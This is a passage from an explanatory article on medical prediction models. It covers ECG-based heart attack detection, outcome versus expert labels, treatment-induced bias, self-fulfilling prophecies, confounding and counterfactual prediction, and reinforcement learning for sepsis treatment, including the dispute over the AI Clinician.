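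Doctors did not act on the model's output in any of these studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Marchetta, Granata and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to July 2026 and concludes that nobody has yet shown that detecting blocked arteries this way improves patient outcomes. A randomised trial in Lugano, Switzerland, is now testing whether it does. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah (2025), the researchers plan to enrol 500 people with a suspected heart attack but no clear ST elevation, and to show doctors the AI's reading of the ECG for half of them.

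The Lugano researchers will compare patients from the two groups in pairs, looking first at whether either patient died of heart disease within 30 days. If that doesn't separate the two, they will compare whether doctors began treating a blocked artery within two hours, then the exact time to treatment, and finally the highest troponin level. Few of the 500 patients are likely to die within a month, so two surrogate endpoints, treatment speed and troponin, will probably decide most of the comparisons that have a winner. The researchers expect to finish collecting data for the main result in August 2027.

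### A trial of alerts from a model trained on deaths

The strongest evidence that a model trained on outcomes can help patients comes from Taiwan. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) used a model that estimates a patient's risk of death from their ECG readings. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 physicians to usual care or to a group whose physicians received the model's report, with a warning if the risk was high. The threshold for high risk was the 95th percentile of an earlier, healthier population, and about 10% of emergency and hospital patients exceeded it.

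Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the usual-care group died. The death rate in the alert group was 0.83 times that in the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), a range that only just excludes no effect. The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate with alerts was 0.69 times the rate without them (0.53 to 0.90).

Such trials are rare. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before it had reducing deaths as the main goal. The later review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other trial among those it covered that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

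Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, those in the alert group received more intensive care, and fewer died of heart disease (0.2%, compared with 2.4% in the usual-care group). If the two groups were about equal in size and a tenth of each had high-risk ECGs, that difference would account for about 18 of the roughly 56 fewer deaths in all. Most of the reduction would then have come from other causes of death, although the model reads only ECGs. In the usual-care group, a high score also predicted death from cancer and sepsis. The alert may have worked by prompting doctors to take another look at a very ill patient, whatever the illness.

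The trial took place at only two hospitals, and the upper end of the confidence interval is close to no effect, so other hospitals should repeat it. Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a separate trial of 43,234 patients, in which AI alerts for heart attacks with ST elevation shortened the time to treatment from 96 to 82 minutes.

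### The limits of outcome labels

Outcome data takes time to collect. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality*, Tsaban, Harari and colleagues (2026) developed a model that predicts death within a year, using data from patients treated between 2014 and 2019. Anyone who trains on such a label must wait at least a year after the last patient's ECG, and treatment may have changed by the time doctors use the model.

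Chance makes rare outcomes noisy. A patient with a 2% risk of dying either dies or survives, so one label reveals very little about the risk. If p is the true risk and n is the number of similar patients, the margin of error of the estimated risk is about:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a risk of 2% measured in 1,000 patients, the 95% margin of error is 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would struggle to tell 2% from 2.5% even if all 1,000 outcomes were recorded correctly.

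Some outcomes are missing because a patient moved away or never had the test, and others are misleading. A blocked artery can reopen by itself before the angiogram, so the ECG may show a blockage that the angiogram does not. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* reports that the model flagged 96.3% of heart attacks in which the angiogram showed little or no blood flow, but 86.9% of those in which flow was normal, which is consistent with some arteries having reopened. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Electrocardiogram Detecting Culprit Vessel Blood Flow Abnormality* describes a planned study that aims to solve the timing problem by recording an ECG during the angiogram in more than 700 patients.

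Pain reports have their own biases. Stress and isolation can make the same knee hurt more, and people use rating scales differently. If older men tend to understate their pain, a network trained on their answers will predict too little pain for knees that look like theirs. The knee study could test whether the network's score predicted the pain patients reported, but it had no independent measurement of the pain they felt.

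Doctors also can't decide what to do from a predicted risk alone. Treatment may already have lowered the recorded risk, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma, and a patient at high risk may not benefit from more treatment. Even when the next step is clear, it may not happen. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial with 23,745 participants in which software selected people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, for diagnostic tests. Doctors found atrial fibrillation or a related disorder in 5.63% of high-risk people in the software group and 4.93% of those under usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. The figure was 9.41% among those who had the tests, but people who accept an invitation to be tested may differ from those who don't.

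### When an expert label is the better choice

An expert label is better than an outcome label when the finding is visible and the right response is known. If a feeding tube has gone into a patient's lung instead of the stomach, a radiologist can see it on the X-ray and staff must remove it at once. A label recording whether the patient later developed pneumonia would add noise, because some patients with a misplaced tube are unharmed and many with a correctly placed one still get pneumonia.

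Expert labels also make sense for diseases too rare to provide enough outcomes to train on, and for harms that take decades to appear. They may be the only labels available when nobody records the outcome, as with most of the health questions people ask language models. They are safer for findings that doctors nearly always treat successfully, because a model trained only on outcomes could rate those findings as harmless.

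Developers can often use both kinds of label. They can train a network on a large set of expert readings, adjust it on a smaller set with outcomes, and reserve patients with reliable outcome data for testing. When experts have to supply the label, they should have more information than the model will. In the Swedish study, a cardiologist settled the most ambiguous cases by watching recordings of the angiograms, which showed the artery itself.

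## Correcting for the treatment patients already received

A model trained on accurate outcome labels can still give wrong risk estimates, because a patient's outcome depends on their care as well as their illness. Pneumonia models from the 1990s rated asthma patients as low-risk because intensive care had kept those patients alive, and the models linked their survival to asthma instead of the care. Tal calls this fault target specification bias.

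*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the study's team dropped its neural network. The team could have retrained it without asthma patients or removed asthma from the inputs, but nobody could tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, although its AUC on one dataset was 0.77 and the network's was 0.86. Logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but it gives each characteristic a visible weight that a doctor can correct.

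Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up risk scores for each characteristic and for some pairs of characteristics, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. It was more accurate than the four other methods they compared. It also assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, chronic lung disease, or a history of chest pain. The original team had not noticed the last two patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

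Doctors can delete the asthma score or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the records don't show how far to raise it, because so few asthma patients went without special care. Deleting the score may not be enough, since wheezing is another input and could identify many of the same people. Doctors can correct only the patterns that look wrong to them. If treatment had reduced a very high risk to slightly above average, nobody would have questioned the graph.

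### Treatment that shows in the inputs

Past treatment can also affect a model through its inputs. A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space around it (pneumothorax). Doctors treat this by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

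| Collapsed lungs in the test | AUC | Correct when the model reported a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 60% |
| All cases | 0.87 | |

The model did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The overall AUC did not reveal this because most of the test cases already had a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found further evidence that such models rely on drains. Their confidence that a lung had collapsed was higher when a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

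More careful labelling would not solve this, because the drains remain visible in the images even if a radiologist confirms every collapsed lung. A developer can expose the problem by changing the mix of test images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training sets in which 75% of the images with a collapsed lung show a drain and 75% of the other images do not. Its test sets have equal numbers of images with and without a drain, both for collapsed lungs and for the other cases. A model that relied only on drains would be right 75% of the time on the training images and 50% of the time on the test images. For a tool meant to find new cases, a simpler check is to test it only on X-rays taken before treatment.

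### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's own predictions begin to influence treatment. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse outcome prediction models, which estimate the probability of a health outcome from a patient's characteristics. In their setting, a hospital treats the patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse than before the hospital used it, and self-fulfilling if:

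AUC after deployment ≥ AUC before deployment

Their main result is that a model can be both. They prove it for a simple case in which the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for the group with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall, because the difference between the groups' outcomes grows and makes them easier to tell apart.

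Their example is a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they go untreated, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with treatment and 55% without. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without.

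| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only, as the model advises | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Fast tumours only | 55% | 40% | 47.5% | 0.58 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast ones. Before the change, both were 60%. Afterwards, 60 of every 80 survivors had slow tumours (75%) and 80 of every 120 non-survivors had fast ones (67%), which raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks more accurate even though ten more of every 100 patients die. Treating only the fast tumours would also halve radiotherapy, but between two and three more of every 100 patients would die, and the AUC would fall slightly.

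Checking calibration after deployment would have revealed the change, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive and only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either treatment has not changed or treatment makes no difference to the outcome. In both cases, using the model does not change the outcome it predicts, so they conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong when treatment has other effects. If radiotherapy did not improve survival for patients with fast tumours, the model would stay calibrated, and patients who no longer received radiotherapy would avoid its side effects without reducing their chance of survival.

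### Monitoring a model in use

A model's AUC can drop because the model is helping patients. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, the other half have a 10% risk, and none of them takes a preventive drug. The clinic uses a model to give the drug to the high-risk half, and their risk falls to 15%. The share of all patients who have a heart attack falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If the clinic withdrew the model for poor accuracy, the heart attack rate would rise again.

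van Amsterdam and colleagues list what a change in AUC implies in each version of their simple case:

| Earlier practice | Patients treated under the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

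Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals adopted without proper testing. The proof also doesn't cover the usual situation, in which doctors have treated some patients and not others. Even so, the table shows that a rule such as "investigate if the AUC drops" can both raise false alarms and miss real problems. According to the researchers, guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance.

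A hospital should therefore also track how many patients in each group receive the treatment and how they fare. In the radiotherapy example, it would see that patients with fast tumours were no longer treated and that more of them died. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, add that hospitals should measure how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors respond with fluids and steroids, many of its warnings will look false because the treatment worked. If doctors ignored the warnings and blood pressure stayed normal, the model was wrong. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction still provides only weak evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time.

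Retraining on new data can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive ECMO and they die. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. If the machines improve in the meantime, the hospital will never find out that these patients could now survive.

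Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) that retraining should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. They add that large datasets may include patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. These patients are informative but may not be typical, because a doctor who overrules a prediction may have seen a reason for hope that isn't in the records.

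### When treatment decisions hide the outcome

Doctors can create the same loop without a model. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest arrive at hospital in a coma. If doctors believe a patient will never wake, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction, but nobody knows whether the patient would have woken.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients from one American centre who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or after organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For each patient, three or more experts separately estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 36% of cases, every expert who reviewed the case put the chance below 1%. In 16% they all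 put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

The experts also reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome, and never rated the chance of recovery below the 25–50% band. This shows that they could recognise patients with a good outlook, but not whether they were right about the patients they knew had died. They had also built their expertise in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so they may share the pessimism that the researchers wanted to check.

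A developer who wants to predict recovery has to decide how to handle these patients' labels. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained models using ten methods on data from 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom died after doctors withdrew life support. The table shows four of the methods. Its last column gives the share of those 1,650 patients for whom the model predicted at most a 1% chance of recovery, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue life support.

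| Label for patients taken off life support | AUC on patients with known outcomes | Rated at 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| None (left out of training) | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| No recovery | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on life support | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Estimate of the most optimistic expert | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The AUCs are practically identical, so a developer can't use the usual test to choose between the methods. Yet for 19.6% of the patients taken off life support, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The choice of label could therefore determine whether a future patient stays on life support. Schoeffer and colleagues call this problem "label indeterminacy" and argue that developers should look for something else to predict that would still help doctors decide.

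Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, instead measured what a developer gives up by following the experts. They used 2,497 patients from the same research programme. For 1,068 the outcome was known, and 726 of these recovered. For the other 1,429, Shen and colleagues used the average of the experts' estimates as the label. They trained neural networks to minimise:

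loss = error on known outcomes + λ × (prediction − experts' average)²

The second term is an average over the patients with unknown outcomes, and λ (lambda) sets how much the experts' opinions count. A separate setting gave extra weight to patients known not to have recovered. Shen and colleagues also trained XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
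|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| XGBoost with experts' averages as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Network with moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Network with strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery), so lower is better. The network trained only on known outcomes was the most accurate for patients like those in its training data, most of whom recovered. For the others, its predictions differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because it predicted much higher chances of recovery. The network closest to the experts was close partly because it predicted a low chance of recovery for nearly everyone, including patients who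 recovered. Its Brier score of 0.407 is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by predicting 50% for every patient. The AUC doesn't show these differences because it measures only how well a network ranks patients by their chance of recovery.

The networks may face this trade-off because they had few inputs, such as age, heart rhythm and early reflexes, while the experts also saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity. If two patients have the same inputs but only one had a scan suggesting no hope of recovery, the network must give both the same probability. More inputs might reduce the trade-off, but they wouldn't show whether the experts were right. Better evidence could come from countries where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing life support. Elmer and colleagues cite studies from such places, but warn that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients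 they expect to die.

### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

For most decisions, the records include some similar patients who received different treatments, and a developer can use them to estimate what each treatment would do. An ordinary model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y for patients with characteristics X under whatever care they received. Prediction under intervention estimates two counterfactual probabilities for the same patients: P(Y₀ = 1 | X) if none of them received the treatment, and P(Y₁ = 1 | X) if all of them did.

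Invented figures for 200 pneumonia patients show the difference. Doctors admit most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted | 80 | 20 |
| Deaths among those admitted | 16 (20%) | 1 (5%) |
| Deaths among those sent home | 8 (40%) | 4 (5%) |

The risk of death if everyone went home would be 22.5%, the average of 40% and 5%. If the developer has no record of severity, the usual shortcuts don't produce this figure. Ignoring treatment gives 14.5%, the death rate among all 200 patients. Using only the patients who went home gives 12%, because most of them were mild cases. Adding admission as an input makes admission look dangerous, since 17% of admitted patients died, compared with 12% of those who went home. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns about all three shortcuts and recommends that developers state in advance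 which treatment decision a model should support and which risk it should therefore predict.

If severity is in the records, the developer can correct for it. One method, inverse probability weighting, weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. 20% of severe cases went home, so each of those patients counts as five, and their eight deaths count as 40. Mild cases had an 80% chance of going home, so each mild case sent home counts as 1.25, and their four deaths count as five. The total is 45 deaths among 200 patients, the correct rate of 22.5%. The same calculation for admission gives 12.5%. Another method, G-computation, fits a model that predicts outcomes from severity and treatment, then uses it to predict every patient's outcome, first as if they were sent home and then as if they were admitted.

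The difference between a patient's two predicted risks is the estimated effect of treatment. Here, admission prevents 20 deaths per 100 severe cases and none among mild ones. In the radiotherapy example, treatment saves 20 of every 100 patients with fast tumours and five of every 100 with slow ones. A centre that ranked patients by treatment effect would therefore have kept radiotherapy for the fast tumours. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that showing both predictions also lets patients apply their own values.

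Once a patient takes a drug for high blood pressure, later readings already reflect the drug's effect. A model that makes a new prediction at each visit will understate the risk if it subtracts the drug's benefit again. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) presents models that give consistent estimates from one visit to the next, provided the developer knows which factors affect which.

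### The assumption that data cannot check

All these corrections assume that there is no unmeasured confounding. A confounder is something that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as severity does in the pneumonia example. The assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how each patient would fare with or without it:

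(Y₀, Y₁) ⊥ T | X

T is the treatment, and the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The data cannot confirm this because each patient has only one observed outcome. Suppose 80 of 100 treated patients survive and 50 of 100 untreated patients do, and all 200 look alike in the records. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Survivors among 100 treated | Survivors among 100 untreated |
|---|---|---|
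| All patients are equally ill, and treatment raises survival from 50% to 80% | 80 | 50 |
| Treatment does nothing. Robust patients survive 90% of the time and frail ones 40%. Doctors treated 80 robust and 20 frail patients, and left 20 robust and 80 frail ones untreated | 72 + 8 = 80 | 18 + 32 = 50 |

Treating the untreated patients would save 30 of them if the treatment works, but none if doctors had just chosen the robust patients to treat. A million more records with the same columns would show the same percentages, so they couldn't tell us which explanation is right. That requires information from outside those columns, such as a measure of frailty or a trial.

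The methods also need some patients of each kind to have received each treatment. Developers can check this requirement, called positivity, by looking for groups whom doctors always or never treat. If doctors admit every pneumonia patient with asthma, no weighting can recover these patients' risk at home, because the data include none who were sent home. Schoeffer and colleagues report that their cardiac arrest data meet neither requirement. Some patients had such poor signs that doctors almost never continued life support, and the decisions also depended on unrecorded conversations with families.

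Developers can still make the assumption easier to judge by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend in their 2024 paper. In their example of surgery or radiotherapy for lung cancer, age affects both the choice of treatment and survival, so the analysis must adjust for it. A gene variant that affects survival is not a confounder if doctors never tested for it. The diagram's accuracy depends on the knowledge of the people who draw it, so clinicians who make these treatment decisions should help to draw it and say what else influences their choices.

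A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the table above, frailty explains the whole difference only if 80% of treated patients are robust, compared with 20% of untreated ones, and robust patients survive more than twice as often as frail ones. A clinician may know whether such a large imbalance is believable. Developers can also look for something that changes treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with emergency department shifts.

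### Using trials and imitating them

A randomised trial removes the problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. Most trials are too small to estimate effects for many kinds of patient, but a developer can use an existing trial to test a simple rule before a hospital adopts it. The developer keeps only the patients whose random assignment matched the rule. Suppose a trial of radiotherapy had 100 treated and 100 untreated patients with each kind of tumour. To test the cancer centre's rule, the developer would take the treated patients with slow tumours and the untreated patients with fast tumours, and find 60 + 20 = 80 survivors among 200, or 40%. The same calculation for treating everyone gives 50%. The centre would have seen that its rule was harmful without withholding treatment from any new patients. This estimate holds only if doctors follow the rule exactly, which they may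 not.

When there is no suitable trial, developers can imitate one with ordinary records, an approach called target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would have run, including who could enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome to count. They then find patients in the records who fit this plan and adjust for differences between the groups. Writing the plan first prevents some mistakes. For example, if a researcher compares patients who completed six weeks of radiotherapy with everyone else, a patient who died in week three of treatment counts as untreated, which makes radiotherapy look better than it is. In a trial, that patient would belong to the radiotherapy group from the first day. The plan does not remove unmeasured confounding, because doctors chose the treatments.

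Imitating a trial of a prediction model is harder than imitating a trial of a drug. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates three steps: a clinician uses the model, decides on a treatment, and the patient receives it. Records usually show the treatment, but may not show whether the clinician looked at the prediction. Even if the records show this, the clinician may have changed the recommendation, or the patient may not have received the chosen treatment. A researcher therefore has to specify whether they are comparing having the model with not having it, or following its advice with ignoring it. If clinicians ignore the advice mainly for their sickest patients, following it will look beneficial even when the advice is useless.

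## Training a treatment policy with a reward

The methods so far compare treatments at a single decision. A patient with sepsis in intensive care needs a new decision every few hours, and each one affects the patient's condition at the next. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the whole sequence. A state summarises the patient's condition at one moment, an action is the treatment given then, and a reward is a number for how good the result was. The software looks for the treatment policy with the highest value, meaning the highest expected total reward:

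V(π) = Eπ[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. If the rewards added up to the patient's utility, this would be Weisenthal's treatment problem spread over time.

Developers train a treatment program on records of what doctors did, because doctors can't let it experiment with doses on patients the way a program learning a game can experiment with moves.

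### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give. The researchers built the system from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

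| Part | AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables such as vital signs and blood results |
| Action | One of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels |
| Step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours |
| Reward | +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and nothing before then |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |

The researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. The value of an action, Q, then depends on the states that may follow:

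Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

Suppose a vasopressor leads to a state worth 80 in 70% of cases and to one worth −20 in the rest. The vasopressor's value is 0.99 × (56 − 6) = 49.5. If extra fluid leads to each state half the time, its value is 29.7, so the software chooses the vasopressor. The values of later states depend on later choices, so the software repeats the calculation until its choices stop changing. The researchers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the software from recommending treatments that doctors almost never gave.

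The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Death rates were also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

An approximate formula in Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, converts these values into death rates:

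V ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

T is the number of steps and m is the death rate. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%. The actual rate in the test data, which recorded only deaths in hospital, was 16.4%. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, and the rate would be at most 8% even if every stay were too short for discounting to matter. The estimate therefore implies that changing the doses of two familiar treatments would prevent at least half of the deaths. An error in the estimate is more likely, since new sepsis treatments had, as the researchers noted, failed to reduce mortality for 10 to 15 years.

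### Judging a new policy on old data

Researchers estimate a new policy's value by giving more weight to patients whom doctors treated as the policy would have done. This extends inverse probability weighting from one decision to many. For patient i, the weight is:

wᵢ = Π [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)]

The symbol Π means that the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would. With Rᵢ as the patient's total reward, the estimated value for N patients is:

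V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢRᵢ

The estimate is right on average if the states record everything that affected both treatment and survival, but it may need an enormous number of patients. When the policy recommends one action per state, a patient gets zero weight if the doctor chose differently even once. If doctors choose the recommended action 80% of the time at each of 18 steps, 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients match throughout. Out of 1,000 patients, the estimate would use only 18, each representing about 56. If four of those 18 died, the estimated death rate would be 22%, give or take 19 percentage points. With 72 hourly steps and the same 80% agreement, only about one patient in ten million would match throughout.

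Gottesman and colleagues found even less overlap when they trained their own sepsis policy on the Boston data. Only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. With a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. By one estimate, the best policy was never to give fluid or vasopressors, because the estimate counted only patients whose doctors had given neither, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

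The AI Clinician's developers divided by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. They also assumed that the policy would follow its own recommendation only 99% of the time, so that no patient's weight was exactly zero. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, one mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would. Most patients therefore have little effect on the estimate.

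A developer can detect the problem by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of patients when all weights are the same and falls toward one when one patient has nearly all the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The effective sample size was 93.6 for 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, far below the commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was about 980 trillion. Two methods of estimating the policy's value differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. Correcting the reward for confounding reduced the difference to 0.007, but both estimates could still be wrong.

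### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper's figures, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They attributed this to the weighting, under which the death of a very ill patient despite good care counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something different.

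Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that their policy could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That is a good answer to the suggestion that the policy simply avoids treatment, but the 84.5 still comes mainly from patients whose treatment happened to match the policy, and they could be unusual in other ways.

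Critics also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure drops and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor within the same four hours, the averaged record can show a vasopressor and normal pressure. The software could then learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Shorter steps would capture the drop in pressure but would leave fewer patients whose treatment matched the software's recommendations throughout. Researchers were still studying the choice of step length in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

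Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It scored well, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They were right that the case is weak evidence about their system, but it is a reason to have doctors review a policy's recommendations instead of relying on its score alone.

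The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the policy's recommendations is weaker evidence for the policy than it seems. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses, using recommendations from their own policy, random doses and no treatment. All three plots had a similar U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was smallest. Sicker patients die more often, and they receive much larger doses, which are far from almost any recommendation.

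Small technical choices can also change which treatments a policy recommends. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that changing the reward, step length, inputs or random seed can significantly alter a sepsis policy.

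By 2019 the two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and two of his co-authors helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that learning from records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. The reply to Jeter and colleagues describes the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

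### Rewarding survival or intermediate values

A reward for survival arrives once, after as many as 18 decisions, so the software needs data from many patients to learn which decisions mattered. Jeter and colleagues wanted additional rewards for short-term goals, such as normal blood pressure, to provide feedback at every step. Komorowski and colleagues defended survival as the result that matters to patients. They cited trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to sepsis deaths, and others suggesting that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. The 2019 guidelines warn that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead to harmful doses of vasopressors.

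A badly designed reward can also pay for the same improvement repeatedly. Suppose a policy earns 1 point whenever lactate falls and loses nothing when it rises. A patient whose lactate falls from 4 to 2 in one step earns 1 point. A patient whose lactate goes from 4 to 3, back to 4, and so on, earns a point for every fall without getting better. The developer can prevent this by also charging for rises:

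extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

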